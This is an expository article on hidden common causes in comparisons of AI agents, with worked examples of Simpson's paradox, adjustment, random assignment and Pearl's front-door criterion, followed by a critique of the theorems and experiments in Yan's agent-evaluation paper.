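# Hidden common causes in comparisons of AI agents, and random assignment as the remedy

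## How an unrecorded factor can reverse a comparison of two agents

A hidden common cause is an unrecorded factor that influences two things, so that they rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. In comparisons of AI systems, the two things are usually the choice of system and the quality of the result. If people give one system harder work, its results will look worse, and readers who don't know about the harder work will probably blame the system. Statisticians call this error confounding. The standard remedy, which dates from the 1920s, is to assign each piece of work to a system at random, for example by flipping a coin.

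AI developers often work from logs, where this error is easy to make. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that earlier settings and rules, not chance, shaped what those logs contain. One of their examples is a router, a program that passes each query to one of several language models. If the router sends harder queries to a larger model, that model can look worse than a smaller one simply because its queries were harder.

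### Agents, scores and potential outcomes

An agent is the AI system being compared, meaning a model together with the software (the harness) that lets it act, for instance by running commands or editing files. The condition is the test's task, user, tools, time limit and computing resources. The score is the outcome the test measures, such as task success, a merged pull request or a detected cancer. *A Computational Theory for Efficient Mini Agent Evaluation with Causal Guarantees* (Yan, 2025) divides agent evaluation in much the same way, into subject, condition and metric. Assignment is the process that determines which agent or condition each task, user or patient gets. It might be a company's routing rule, a user's habit or a coin flip.

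A potential outcome is the score a task would receive if it went to a particular agent. With two agents, A and B, every task has two potential outcomes, and the effect of using A rather than B on that task is the difference between them. If the task goes to only one agent, we observe only one of these outcomes. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, describe this problem in the records of live language-model services, where each record holds the outcome only for the model that answered. A software task, unlike a patient, can sometimes go to both agents (a crossed design), but real users mostly want their work done once.

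Potential outcomes also require an agent's name to refer to a single version of the agent. Imbens and Rubin (2010), in *Causality*, give the example of aspirin tablets, some fresh and some too old to work fully, so that "took an aspirin" can mean either of two treatments. Similarly, if a developer swaps an agent's underlying model halfway through a test, the agent's name refers to two treatments.

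A common cause is anything that influences both the assignment and the score. A causal diagram represents claims about causes, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For the router, the diagram has arrows from difficulty to the choice of model, from difficulty to the score, and from the choice of model to the score. The comparison is meant to measure only the last of these effects. But difficulty also links the choice of model to the score, so a raw difference in scores combines the two connections.

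### A thousand tasks and two agents

Suppose a company uses two coding agents, A and B, and has a log of 1,000 finished tasks. Half the tasks were easy and half were hard, but the log doesn't record which. A succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while B succeeds on 85% and 45%, so A is 5 percentage points better on both. Perhaps because they have noticed this, users send A most of the hard tasks, which make up 80% of A's work and 20% of B's.

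| Tasks | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 of 100 (90%) | 340 of 400 (85%) |
| Hard | 200 of 400 (50%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |
| All | 290 of 500 (58%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |

The log contains only the bottom row, where B leads by 19 points. If a manager read it and dropped A, they would lose 5 points on easy tasks and 5 on hard ones.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, describes a real medical case with the same structure, a comparison of two kidney-stone procedures from a 1986 paper by Charig and colleagues. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients, and a less invasive puncture procedure succeeded in 83% of another 350. Yet surgery did better both among patients with smaller stones (93% against 87%) and among those with larger stones (73% against 69%). Of the patients with larger stones, 77% had surgery, compared with only 24% of those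 with smaller stones. Stone size was recorded in this case, whereas the corresponding factor was missing from the agents' log.

This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, or the Yule–Simpson paradox. It can occur in observed differences but never in effects, because the effect over all tasks is an average of the effects on easy and hard tasks, weighted by how common each kind is. If both effects are positive, their average is too. So when an observed comparison reverses, the two agents must have had different mixes of easy and hard tasks.

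A split much milder than the example's 80/20 can also reverse the comparison. Each agent's success rate is 40 points lower on hard tasks than on easy ones, so each extra percentage point of hard tasks lowers its overall score by 0.4 points. A's 5-point lead disappears when its share of hard tasks exceeds B's by 12.5 percentage points, for example 56.25% against 43.75%, and any larger gap puts B ahead.

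Users of real systems choose different models for different tasks. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026), paying Claude.ai users chose Opus, then the company's most capable class of model, 4 percentage points more than average for coding and 7 points less for tutoring. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes an earlier Anthropic analysis of two million conversations and transcripts from November 2025, in which success rates fell as the work grew more complex. Together, these findings show both links that confounding needs, since the kind of work affects which model people choose and how often the model succeeds. However, coding is not the same as difficulty, and neither analysis measures how far a comparison between models would be off.

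### Splitting the gap into effect and bias

Write Z for the agent that a task actually got, Y for the score it actually received, and Y(A) and Y(B) for its two potential outcomes. E stands for an average, and the upright bar for "among tasks where". The observed gap is E(Y | Z = A) − E(Y | Z = B). Now add and subtract a quantity that nobody observes, the average score that A's own tasks would have received from B:

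observed gap = { E(Y(A) | Z = A) − E(Y(B) | Z = A) } + { E(Y(B) | Z = A) − E(Y(B) | Z = B) }

The left-hand braces contain the effect of A on the tasks that A got. The right-hand braces contain what *The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter on experiments, calls selection bias, which is the difference that would remain between the two sets of tasks if B had done them all.

In the example, B would have succeeded on 85 of A's 100 easy tasks and 180 of its 400 hard ones, or 53% overall. The effect of using A instead of B on these tasks is 58 − 53 = +5 points. The selection bias is 53 − 77 = −24 points. These add up to the −19-point difference in the log.

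Good judgement in assigning cases can also reverse a comparison, as an invented example from Imbens and Rubin shows. Four patients would survive 7, 5, 5 and 7 years after surgery, and 1, 6, 1 and 8 years on a drug, so surgery is better by two years on average. A doctor who knew all this in advance would operate on the first and third patients and give the drug to the others. The records would then show an average survival of six years after surgery and seven on the drug, so the drug would appear better.

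The formula splits that gap of −1 year into an effect of +5 on the patients who had surgery and a selection bias of −6. The average effect over all four patients, +2, is not part of this sum. For the two coding agents, the two effects are equal because A's advantage is 5 points on every task. Users who are good at matching agents to tasks would produce a similarly misleading record.

### What adjustment can recover

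If the log recorded each task's difficulty, we could easily correct the comparison by measuring A and B separately on easy and hard tasks, then averaging each agent's two rates, weighted by how common each kind of task is. This would give 70% for A and 65% for B, recovering the 5-point difference. This method, called adjustment, compares agents within groups that are alike on recorded factors, or reweights the records to the same end.

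Adjustment needs every agent to have some chance of getting every kind of task, a requirement called positivity. If A had never received an easy task, we would have nothing to compare with B's results on easy tasks. Adjustment also needs the recorded factors to capture every common cause. Tsiourvas and colleagues make this assumption for their routing method, stating that among queries with the same recorded features, the choice of model must be unrelated to the potential outcomes. We cannot confirm this from the log. Frauen and colleagues list as an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are ever enough.

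Without the difficulty column, no calculation can recover the true difference between A and B. In a second company, all tasks might be equally hard, with A succeeding on 58% of them and B on 77%. Its log would look exactly like the first company's, with 290 successes out of 500 for A and 385 out of 500 for B. Any formula must therefore give the same answer for both companies, even though A is 5 points better in the first and 19 points worse in the second. Statisticians say that the effect is not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would leave it undetermined. A longer log would only make the estimates of 58% and 77% more precise. Frauen and colleagues make the same point about an automatic judge that favours long answers, where more judgements only refine the biased estimate.

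Adjusting for a rough record of difficulty removes only part of the bias. Suppose somebody labels each task easy or hard and is right 80% of the time, whichever agent did the work. A now scores about 52% on tasks labelled hard and B scores 65%. On tasks labelled easy, A scores 70% and B about 83%. B still leads by almost 13 points in both groups, so the adjustment has removed only about 6 of the 24 points of bias. Worse, the result looks careful because B wins at every recorded level of difficulty.

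### Letting a coin decide

If a coin flip assigns each of the same 1,000 tasks to A or B, each agent can expect about 250 easy tasks and 250 hard ones. A then scores about 70% and B about 65%. The raw gap is the effect of using A instead of B, and we don't need to record difficulty or adjust for it.

The proof that this works in general takes only a few lines. Let U stand for everything about a task that might bear on its score: its difficulty, the user's patience, things nobody has thought of. U and the two potential outcomes are already settled before the coin lands, and the coin picks A with the same probability p whatever they are:

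P(Z = A | Y(A), Y(B), U) = p

The right-hand side contains neither the potential outcomes nor U, and that is exactly what it means for the assignment to be independent of them. It follows that the average of Y(B) is the same among the tasks that went to A as among the tasks that went to B. The selection bias is the difference between those two averages, so it is zero. The same holds for Y(A), and what remains is

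E(Y | Z = A) − E(Y | Z = B) = E(Y(A)) − E(Y(B))

which is the average effect over all the tasks. At no point did the argument require anyone to measure U, or even to know what was in it. In the causal diagram, the coin deletes the arrow from difficulty to the choice of agent. Difficulty still affects the score, but it no longer has any connection with who did the work. Nor does the coin have to be fair; any fixed p strictly between 0 and 1 will do.

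*A First Course in Causal Inference* simulates 500 patients and a treatment that lowers their outcome by about 0.5 on average. When a perfectly informed doctor treats only the patients whom the treatment will not harm, the treated patients' average outcome is 2.17 higher than that of the untreated. When a clueless doctor assigns treatment by coin flip, it is 0.55 lower, which is close to the true effect. The clueless doctor is worse for the patients, which is a real drawback of experiments.

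The coin determines which agent a task is assigned to, but users do not always use that agent. If users assigned to A quietly switch to B, the experiment still measures the effect of being assigned A. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 4*, stresses that this can differ from the effect of using A, and that the reasons for switching can reintroduce confounding.

### How unequal the groups can be by luck

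Random assignment guarantees that a comparison is unbiased on average across all possible assignments, but the two groups can still differ in any one trial, and in a small trial they often do.

If 20 tasks, 10 of them hard, are divided at random between two agents, 10 to each, both agents get five hard tasks only about 34% of the time. About 18% of the time, one agent gets seven or more hard tasks, which tilts the comparison by at least 16 points, three times the effect the trial is meant to detect. About once in 87 random divisions, agent A gets eight or more, which puts it at a disadvantage at least as large as the one the users caused.

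For larger trials, suppose we split n tasks at random into groups of n₁ and n₀. The difference between the groups' averages on a feature such as difficulty has variance (n / (n₁n₀)) × s², where s² is the variance of the feature across all the tasks. The square root gives the typical size of the imbalance. *A First Course in Causal Inference* derives this formula for the scores in a trial where the treatment has no effect, but it applies equally to any feature that the assignment cannot change.

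| | 20 tasks | 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Typical difference in the share of hard tasks | 23 points | 2.2 points |
| Resulting tilt in the score gap | 9 points | 0.9 points |
| Standard error of the score gap, all causes | 21 points | 2.1 points |

The standard error in the last row is the usual measure of how far a result may stray by chance, and it already includes the effect of uneven groups. A correctly calculated error bar from a randomised trial therefore covers imbalance in difficulty and in every other unrecorded factor. The 5-point effect is reasonably clear with 2,000 tasks but practically impossible to detect with 20, even though the trial is unbiased at either size. Experimenters who know the difficulty in advance can improve on plain coin flips by randomising separately among the easy tasks and among the hard ones, which splits both kinds evenly between the agents, though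 this only works for factors they can observe.

### Noise, selection and interference

Collecting more data reduces random error but not confounding. With a million tasks in the company's log, B's false lead would still be 19 points, with a standard error of about 0.1. *The Experimental Ideal* gives an example from a 2005 American health survey of nearly 98,000 people, who rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). People who had spent a night in hospital in the past year averaged 2.79, and everyone else 2.07. The difference was 58.9 times its standard error (a ratio called the t-statistic), and a ratio above about 2 conventionally counts as significant. The gap was plainly not due to chance, but the significance test cannot show its cause, which is most likely that sick people go to hospital.

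Selecting which runs to count after random assignment can bias a comparison. Suppose a coin flip decides which agent gets each task, and A scores 70% and B scores 65%. B gives up without an answer on 40% of hard tasks, and the analyst drops every run that has no answer. B's abandoned runs were all failures, so its score on the remaining runs rises to 81%, and it overtakes A. Bulbulia warns of the same problem in psychology experiments that exclude participants who fail an attention check, since the experimental condition may have affected their attention. He uses "confounding" broadly enough to include such cases. In the narrower sense of a common cause of assignment and score, there is no confounding here, because the coin alone determined the assignment. Counting every assigned run removes the bias.

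Interference means that one task's assignment affects another task's score. Everything above assumed no interference. Imbens and Rubin mention that agricultural researchers leave strips of unfertilised land between plots so that fertiliser from one does not leach into the next, and that patients in early AIDS drug trials shared their pills to avoid getting only a placebo. Two coding agents that edit the same repository could easily interfere, since a bug that B introduces on Monday may make A fail a task on Tuesday. Randomly assigning more tasks does not prevent this. The experimenter has to keep the tasks apart, or randomise whole repositories instead of single tasks.

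### Where the ideas came from

The theory takes the phrase "common cause" from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose book *The Direction of Time* was published in 1956, after his death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), his principle is that if two events occur together more often than chance would predict, and neither causes the other, then they share a cause, and the correlation disappears once that cause is held fixed. Reichenbach imagined a theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants and sometimes share tainted food. In the encyclopedia's illustrative numbers, each is ill on 17% of nights, and both are ill on 7.3%, compared with about 2.9% if their illnesses were unconnected. Philosophers still disagree about how far the principle extends,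 particularly in quantum mechanics. When difficulty is held fixed, the two coding agents still differ by 5 points, and that difference is the effect of the agent.

Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow randomised the order of weights in a psychological experiment in the nineteenth century, mainly to stop their subject from guessing what came next. In 1923 Jerzy Neyman, writing about field trials of crop varieties, gave each plot a "potential yield" for every variety, including those that nobody would plant there. He imagined drawing varieties from an urn and showed that the difference in observed averages would be right on average. According to Imbens and Rubin, Ronald Fisher first proposed in 1925 that experimenters should physically randomise their treatments as a basis for inference, and Neyman later insisted that Fisher deserved the credit.

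For the next fifty years statisticians used potential outcomes almost only for randomised experiments. In 1974 Donald Rubin extended the definition to non-randomised data and studied the assignment process itself. When Rubin visited Berkeley in those years, the question came up of why nobody had used the notation that way before. Neyman, by then an emeritus professor there, did not mention that he had invented it, and replied that causal effects outside randomised experiments were too speculative and that statisticians should stick to describing associations.

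## A hidden cause that fixes the choice of agent completely

In the example of the two coding agents, A got most of the hard tasks but not all of them. Yan considers a more extreme case, in which an unrecorded factor settles the choice of agent every time. Yan writes this as S := E, where S is the agent, E is the unrecorded factor, and := means that the left side takes its value from the right. E also affects the score, M. (S and M correspond to Z and Y in the formulas above.)

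Yan calls E a hidden identical common cause, and claims that statistical analysis can never separate E's influence from the agent's unless somebody has assigned the agent at random. Yan explicitly includes methods based on causal diagrams, such as those in Pearl (1995), *Causal diagrams for empirical research*. Yan is right about the most natural version of the case, but the claim is too strong for some other versions, which rarely come up when people compare AI agents.

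### Two explanations for the same log

Suppose half of a company's repositories have automated tests, and the company installs agent A in those and agent B in the rest. S = 1 means the agent is A and E = 1 means the repository has tests, so S and E are always equal. The log lists only the agent and the result for each task. A succeeded at every task, and B failed at every task.

One explanation is M := S, meaning that A always succeeds and B always fails. Another is M := E, meaning that any agent succeeds where there are tests and fails where there are none.

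| Repository | Agent used | Score in the log | Other agent's score if M := S | Other agent's score if M := E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has tests | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Has no tests | B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The explanations differ only in the last two columns, which nobody observes. Pearl works out the effect of an agent by treating each variable as the output of an equation. To force S to a chosen value, he replaces the equation S := E with that value and leaves the other equations alone. If M := S, changing S from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0 to 1, so the effect is 1. If M := E, changing S doesn't change the score, so the effect is 0. If M copies S in 30% of tasks and E in the rest, the log is still the same and the effect is 0.3.

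Pearl calls an effect identifiable if we can compute it uniquely from any positive distribution of the recorded variables that fits the diagram. "Positive" means that every combination of recorded values has some chance of occurring. The distribution in the log above is not positive, because the log contains no successes for B, but adding a little noise makes it positive. If 10% of results flip at random, both explanations predict that A succeeds 90% of the time and B 10%. The effect is 0.8 under one explanation and still 0 under the other, so it is not identifiable, as with the two companies' logs earlier.

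In the causal diagram, an arrow runs from the agent to the score, and the hidden cause E affects both. Pearl calls this shape a bow. When a bow joins the treatment directly to the outcome, the treatment's effect is not identifiable without further assumptions, because any part of the observed association could be due to the hidden cause.

### Adding the missing column

Under Pearl's back-door criterion, a set of recorded variables is enough for adjustment if it blocks every back-door path between agent and score and contains nothing that the agent affects. A back-door path is any route in the diagram between the two that starts with an arrow pointing into the agent, like S ← E → M. Adjusting for E would block the only back-door path here, but nobody recorded E.

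If somebody went back and recorded which repositories had tests, the company still couldn't calculate the effect. The adjustment formula is

E(M | set S = s) = Σₑ E(M | S = s, E = e) × P(E = e)

For agent A it needs A's average score in repositories without tests, but A never worked in one, so positivity fails. The explanations M := S and M := E also predict the same values of E, S and M in every row of this longer log. By contrast, adding the difficulty column in the earlier example recovered the 5-point effect because each agent had done 100 tasks of its rarer kind.

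Regression has the same problem. If an analyst fits M = a + bS + cE, the columns for S and E are identical, so the data determine only the sum b + c. Most statistical software will drop one of the columns, and the coefficient on the other then estimates that sum. Proxies (recorded consequences of a hidden cause, such as the number of files with "test" in their names) don't help either. Some methods can use them to reconstruct the result of adjusting for the hidden cause, but here even a perfect record of E wouldn't separate the two effects.

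Adjustment can still work if E affects the score only through something the company recorded. Suppose the agents never see the tests, and the tests affect the score only by keeping the code working. The company logged whether the code worked when each task began, which was true in 80% of repositories with tests and 20% of those without. Let W be 1 if the code worked, and let the average score be 0.2 + 0.1S + 0.5W. A then averages 0.7 and B 0.3, a gap of 0.4. Among tasks that began with working code, A averages 0.8 and B 0.7. Among the rest, A averages 0.3 and B 0.2. Adjusting for W therefore gives the true effect, 0.1, even though E fixed the choice of agent completely and nobody recorded E. This works because each agent had some tasks that began with working code and some that didn't.

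Pearl opens with a more complicated case of this sort, from the statistician William Cochran. Farmers decide which plots to treat with a soil fumigant based on last year's population of eelworms, a pest that nobody counted. Last year's worms also affect this year's birds and other predators, which affect this year's worms, which affect the oat crop. Pearl shows that three worm counts (before treatment, after it, and at the end of the season) are enough to calculate the fumigant's total effect on yield, provided that his diagram of these causes is right. The derivation works even if the farmers' decisions depend only on last year's worms. It fails if some other unrecorded factor affects both the final worm count and the crop.

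### Nudging the choice from outside

An instrumental variable is something that changes which agent people use but has no other connection with the score. When the relationships are linear, dividing the instrument's effect on the score by its effect on the choice of agent gives the agent's effect on the score, even if a hidden cause influences both the choice and the score.

With S := E, no such variable exists. S has only one input, so anything that changes the agent has to change E first, and E affects the score directly. Suppose the company picks half its teams at random and urges them to write tests. Afterwards 70% of those teams have tests, compared with 30% of the others. Because having tests determines which agent a team uses, the same percentages use A. If success still coincides exactly with having tests and with using A, the urged teams succeed 70% of the time and the others 30%.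 The instrumental-variable formula gives 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, whichever explanation is true. Under M := E the right answer is 0, because the campaign improved results by adding tests. Randomising the campaign lets the company measure the campaign's effect, but not the agent's separate effect, because the campaign acts through E.

The company could instead override its usual rule in one repository out of ten and choose the agent there by coin flip. S would then no longer always equal E, and those repositories would form a small randomised trial.

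If teams could refuse the coin's choice, the coin would be a valid instrument but would not be enough by itself to identify the average effect. Pearl points out that this problem is familiar from clinical trials in which some patients don't take the treatment they drew. The data confine the average effect to a range, and identifying it exactly requires an extra assumption, for instance that the treatment works equally well for everyone.

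### Following the effect through a recorded step

The front-door criterion instead relies on recording a step between cause and effect. In Pearl's example, an unmeasured gene causes both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer. If smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and the gene affects the tar only by making people smoke, we can calculate the effect of smoking on cancer from records of smoking, tar and cancer.

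Z, which earlier stood for the agent, now stands for the intermediate step. The criterion has three conditions. The agent must affect the score only through Z. No hidden cause may link the agent to Z. Any hidden link between Z and the score must run through the choice of agent, so that comparing tasks done by the same agent removes it.

An example with S := E shows this. A and B are the same model on different servers and differ only in speed. A's answer arrives on time (Z = 1) in 80% of tasks and B's in 20%. Whether an answer is late depends only on the server and random network traffic, not on the repository. Users rate the work from 0 to 1, and their average rating is 0.2 + 0.3Z + 0.4E. As before, E is 1 in half the repositories.

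| | Answer on time | Answer late |
|---|---|---|
| A (repositories with tests) | 0.9 (40% of tasks) | 0.6 (10% of tasks) |
| B (repositories without tests) | 0.5 (10% of tasks) | 0.2 (40% of tasks) |

A's average rating is 0.84 and B's is 0.26, so the raw gap is 0.58. A makes an answer 60 percentage points more likely to arrive on time, and arriving on time raises the rating by 0.3, so the true effect of using A is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The other 0.40 of the gap comes from the tests.

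The front-door formula reaches 0.18 without any record of E:

E(M | set S = s) = Σ_z P(Z = z | S = s) × Σ_s′ E(M | S = s′, Z = z) × P(S = s′)

The inner sum estimates the value of an on-time or a late answer, averaged over the work of both agents. An on-time answer gets (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7, and a late one gets (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4. The outer sum weights these values by how often each agent is on time or late. This gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64 for A and 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46 for B, a difference of 0.18.

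S := E makes this calculation easier to understand because the agent column records E exactly. Comparing on-time with late answers from the same agent therefore holds E fixed, which adjusts the effect of punctuality exactly for E. The same perfect match between agent and E makes it impossible to adjust the agent's own effect for E.

The method needs Z to be noisy. If A were always on time and B always late, two of the four cells in the table would be empty, and we couldn't separate the value of punctuality from the value of tests. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) states this requirement formally: both treatments must occur at every value of the intermediate step.

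So Yan's "never" is too strong. It is correct when the agent may affect the score directly and E also has a direct effect. But the front-door theorem, which appears in a paper Yan lists among the methods that must fail, puts no limit on how strongly the hidden cause can influence the choice of agent.

### Four sets of causes behind one answer

The front-door answer depends on the assumption that no arrows are missing from the diagram. S and E are equal in every record, so we can swap one for the other in any equation without changing the log.

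| What determines whether Z is 1 | Average score | True effect of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.2 + 0.3Z + 0.4E | 0.18 |
| Agent | 0.2 + 0.3Z + 0.4S | 0.58 |
| Hidden factor | 0.2 + 0.3Z + 0.4E | 0 |
| Hidden factor | 0.2 + 0.3Z + 0.4S | 0.40 |

All four versions give exactly the same records of agent, punctuality and score, so the front-door formula gives 0.18 for each. That figure is right only in the first row. In the second row, the agent also affects the score other than through punctuality. In the third, repositories with tests get prompt answers from any agent. The company would have to choose between the versions using what it knows about its servers and users, because the log is the same for all of them. Pearl accepts this as the basic limitation of the approach, saying that the assumptions in a diagram usually cannot be tested with nonexperimental data.

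### Why an agent's output rarely qualifies

In most evaluations the natural candidate for Z is the agent's output, such as the code it writes or the answer it gives. This often meets the condition that the agent act on the score only through Z, since a coding agent has few other ways to affect whether the tests pass. (It may fail if human graders know which agent did the work.)

But task difficulty, user skill and the state of the repository usually affect the output too. A hard task leads to worse code from either agent. In such cases, shown in the third and fourth rows of the table, the front-door formula can give an answer that is far too high or far too low. Server delay made a good intermediate step because the repository couldn't affect it, but for most purposes people want to know which agent writes better code, and server delay doesn't measure that.

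The formula also needs both agents to produce each value of Z at least sometimes, but outputs are so detailed that two agents will hardly ever write the same 400-line change. An analyst could reduce each change to a short summary, such as its length. That summary would then have to account for the agent's whole effect on the score.

If other factors influence the output and the company has recorded them, it can adjust for them. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) describes a conditional version of the front-door criterion that does this. But if E itself is one of those factors, the company can't adjust for it, because the cells it needs are empty. Nobody has seen what A would write in a repository without tests.

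*Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (Guo, Wen and Shpitser, 2026) studies what happens when a hidden cause affects the treatment, the intermediate step and the outcome. The effect is then generally not identifiable, but the paper proves that two proxies for the hidden cause can make it identifiable under certain conditions. One condition, which the data cannot test, is that the proxies vary enough with the hidden cause to reveal its influence. The method also depends on how the intermediate step behaves under each treatment at every level of the hidden cause. It might therefore help where difficulty only makes one agent more likely to be chosen, as in the 80/20 example, but if difficulty fixes the choice, half of that information doesn't exist.

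Guo and colleagues say that when hidden confounding is a concern, practical problems rarely meet the front-door assumptions. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* reports that researchers have seldom used the front-door criterion and that it is almost absent from the social sciences. So although there are exceptions to Yan's claim, someone comparing agents would be unwise to count on finding one.

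### Drawing agents at random and assigning them at random

Yan's remedy, random assignment, works here. A coin also fixes the choice of agent completely, so a randomised trial has the same form as S := E, with the coin in place of E. But the coin does not bias the comparison, because it can affect the score only through the choice of agent.

But Yan wants more than a comparison of two agents. An AI system can have far too many possible settings to run a trial for each one, and trials of AI systems are already scarce. In January 2025, Yan searched the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov for completed AI studies with posted results and analysis plans, and found only 13. Seven were randomised, and three of those found a statistically significant effect on their main outcome.

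Yan therefore proposes testing a random sample of agents and using the results to train an evaluation model, a program that predicts an agent's score from a description of the agent and its working conditions. The model could estimate the difference in score between two agents that nobody has tested. Yan requires the agents in the sample to be "independently, randomly, identically sampled" (IRIS) from a single distribution.

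Sampling here can mean drawing the agents to be tested at random from a pool, or using chance to decide which tasks each agent receives. Only random assignment to tasks removes confounding. If a firm draws 100 agents at random from a catalogue but lets each vendor choose the repositories its agent will work on, the comparison between the agents may still be badly confounded. If the firm instead picks two agents by hand and flips a coin to assign each task, it gets an unbiased comparison of those two but learns little about the rest of the catalogue.

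Yan's Theorem 2 states the key requirement, that the agent must be independent of both the recorded conditions and every unlisted factor. But the paper often treats this as part of random sampling. An appendix claims that IRIS implies the absence of confounding and adds that evaluators can satisfy it by deploying agents randomly, but it is the random deployment that makes the agent independent of these factors.

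The same appendix claims that the framework doesn't need the usual assumption of no interference between units if the prediction errors are independent and identically distributed. But this condition mostly reintroduces the same assumption. If an agent leaves a bug that spoils the next agent's task, the errors on those two tasks will probably not be independent.

### The theorems and a worked bound

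The theorems concern the evaluation model's squared error for scores from 0 to 1. If the model predicts 0.7 and the agent scores 0.6, the squared error is 0.01. A prediction is unbiased if its errors average to zero.

| Theorem | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Agent independent of conditions and unlisted factors; predictions unbiased under every condition | A model with lower error on every agent also has lower error on every difference between two agents; if the error on agents shrinks to zero, so does the error on differences |
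| 3 | Unbiased predictions; independent, identically distributed errors; measurements of both agents | The error on the difference is less than twice the larger of the two agents' error bounds |
| 4 | The same, except that the measurements come from randomly drawn agents and need not include either of the two in question | The error on the difference is less than twice the error bound for agents overall |

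Theorem 4 is the one that would let an evaluator skip testing most agents. With n measurements, an average squared error of Ē in those measurements, and confidence 1 − σ, it gives the bound

2 × ( Ē + √( ln(1/σ) / 2n ) )

The square root allows for chance variation in the sample. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about how far an average of bounded numbers can stray from its expected value.

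With 10,000 measurements and 95% confidence (σ = 0.05), the square root is about 0.0122. If the model's average squared error is 0.01, a typical miss of 10 points out of 100, the bound is 2 × (0.01 + 0.0122), or about 0.0445. This allows a typical miss of 21 points in the predicted difference between two agents. Even if the model had predicted all 10,000 scores perfectly, the bound would allow a miss of about 16 points.

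To bring that below 5 points, A's advantage over B in the first example, an evaluator would need about 960,000 measurements and a model that made no errors on them. So even if the theorem is correct, it is of little use for the small differences that often separate competing agents.

### Gaps in the proofs

The proofs of all three theorems start from the same piece of algebra. Let a and b be the evaluation model's errors for two agents on the same task. The squared error in the predicted difference is

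(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab

The proofs then set the average of ab to zero, assuming that the two errors are independent and each averages zero. Assigning agents at random doesn't make these errors independent. On an unusually hard task, both agents would probably do worse than the model predicted. This makes ab positive on average, so the theorems' bounds still hold but are looser than necessary. But if the tasks that are surprisingly hard for one agent tend to be surprisingly easy for the other, ab is negative on average, and the true error can be up to twice the bound.

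Replacing the factor of 2 in Theorem 3's bound with 4 repairs the theorem. Since (a − b)² is at most 2a² + 2b², the new bound holds even if the two errors are not independent. The same inequality repairs the part of Theorem 2 about errors that shrink to zero.

The rest of Theorem 2 is false as stated. In one counterexample, an evaluation model either overrates A by 10 points and underrates B by 10, or does the reverse, depending on luck in its training data. A second model either overrates both agents by 12 points or underrates both by 12. Each model is right on average, and the first has the lower error on both agents. But the first model's prediction of the difference between the agents is always wrong by 20 points, while the second's is always right.

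Theorem 4 has a more serious problem. There are no measurements of the two agents, so the proof replaces each one's error with the average error over all agents. The stated justification is that the agents were drawn from the same population. Random sampling makes a sample representative of the population, but the agents in that population can still be very different from one another.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 agents, the evaluation model predicts 98 perfectly. The other two score 0 or 1 with equal chance on each task, independently of each other, and the model always predicts 0.5 for them. The predictions are unbiased, and measurements from randomly drawn agents and tasks are independent and identically distributed. The average squared error over the pool is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. With a million measurements and 95% confidence, Theorem 4 bounds the error for any pair of agents at roughly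 0.0125. The actual error for the two unpredictable agents is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, about 40 times the bound.

The theorem would hold if its assumption of identically distributed errors meant that each individual agent has the same error distribution. But an evaluator would need to find out whether that is true, and drawing agents at random gives no reason to believe it.

A weaker result does hold. If we draw two agents independently at random and compare them on the same task, the expected squared error of their predicted difference is at most twice the average squared error for the pool. This is true even if the predictions are biased, because for any given task the expected value of ab is the square of the average error across agents, which can't be negative. It follows that at most one random pair in ten can have a squared error over ten times that limit. That might be good enough for screening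 a large catalogue, but it guarantees nothing to a buyer comparing two particular agents, who can't know whether the model predicts those two badly.

This also limits Yan's claim that the framework doesn't need positivity. The evaluation model has to extrapolate from agents that have been tried to those that haven't, and an average over the pool can't show how accurate that extrapolation is for a particular agent.

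### What the experiments randomised

Yan tested the approach in 12 settings, none of which involved randomly deploying agents. In 11 of them, the agents were 2,000 very small prediction programs, roughly half linear formulas and half tiny neural networks, with parameters drawn at random from a normal distribution. Yan trained the evaluation model on 1,600 of these agents and tested it on the other 400.

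One setting used data from a trial of pop-up alerts that warned doctors about acute kidney injury. Each agent was given a patient's record and whether the alert had appeared, predicted whether the patient would die, and was scored on accuracy. The trial had randomised the alerts, but nobody assigned the agents to patients or doctors, and they had no influence on anyone's care, so the experiment could not measure an agent's effect on deaths. Yan acknowledges that random deployment wasn't possible, and offers accuracy on data from randomised trials as a way to approximate how agents would perform if they were deployed at random.

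Every agent in a given setting was also scored on the same records. This crossed design leaves no choice of agent for a hidden cause to influence, so the tests don't show whether the method works when S := E. They do show that an evaluation model can predict the accuracy of small programs, often much better than measuring each program on held-out data (the best model's errors were 24% to 99% smaller).

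The checks on the assumptions were also mixed. Yan tested whether the evaluation model's errors averaged zero, which an unbiased model should pass about 95% of the time. On data from a calculus course, the linear version passed in only 43% of 30 repetitions for one accuracy measure and 33% for another. The test also checks a weaker condition than the theorems require, because a model that overrates half the agents and underrates the other half by the same amount would pass.

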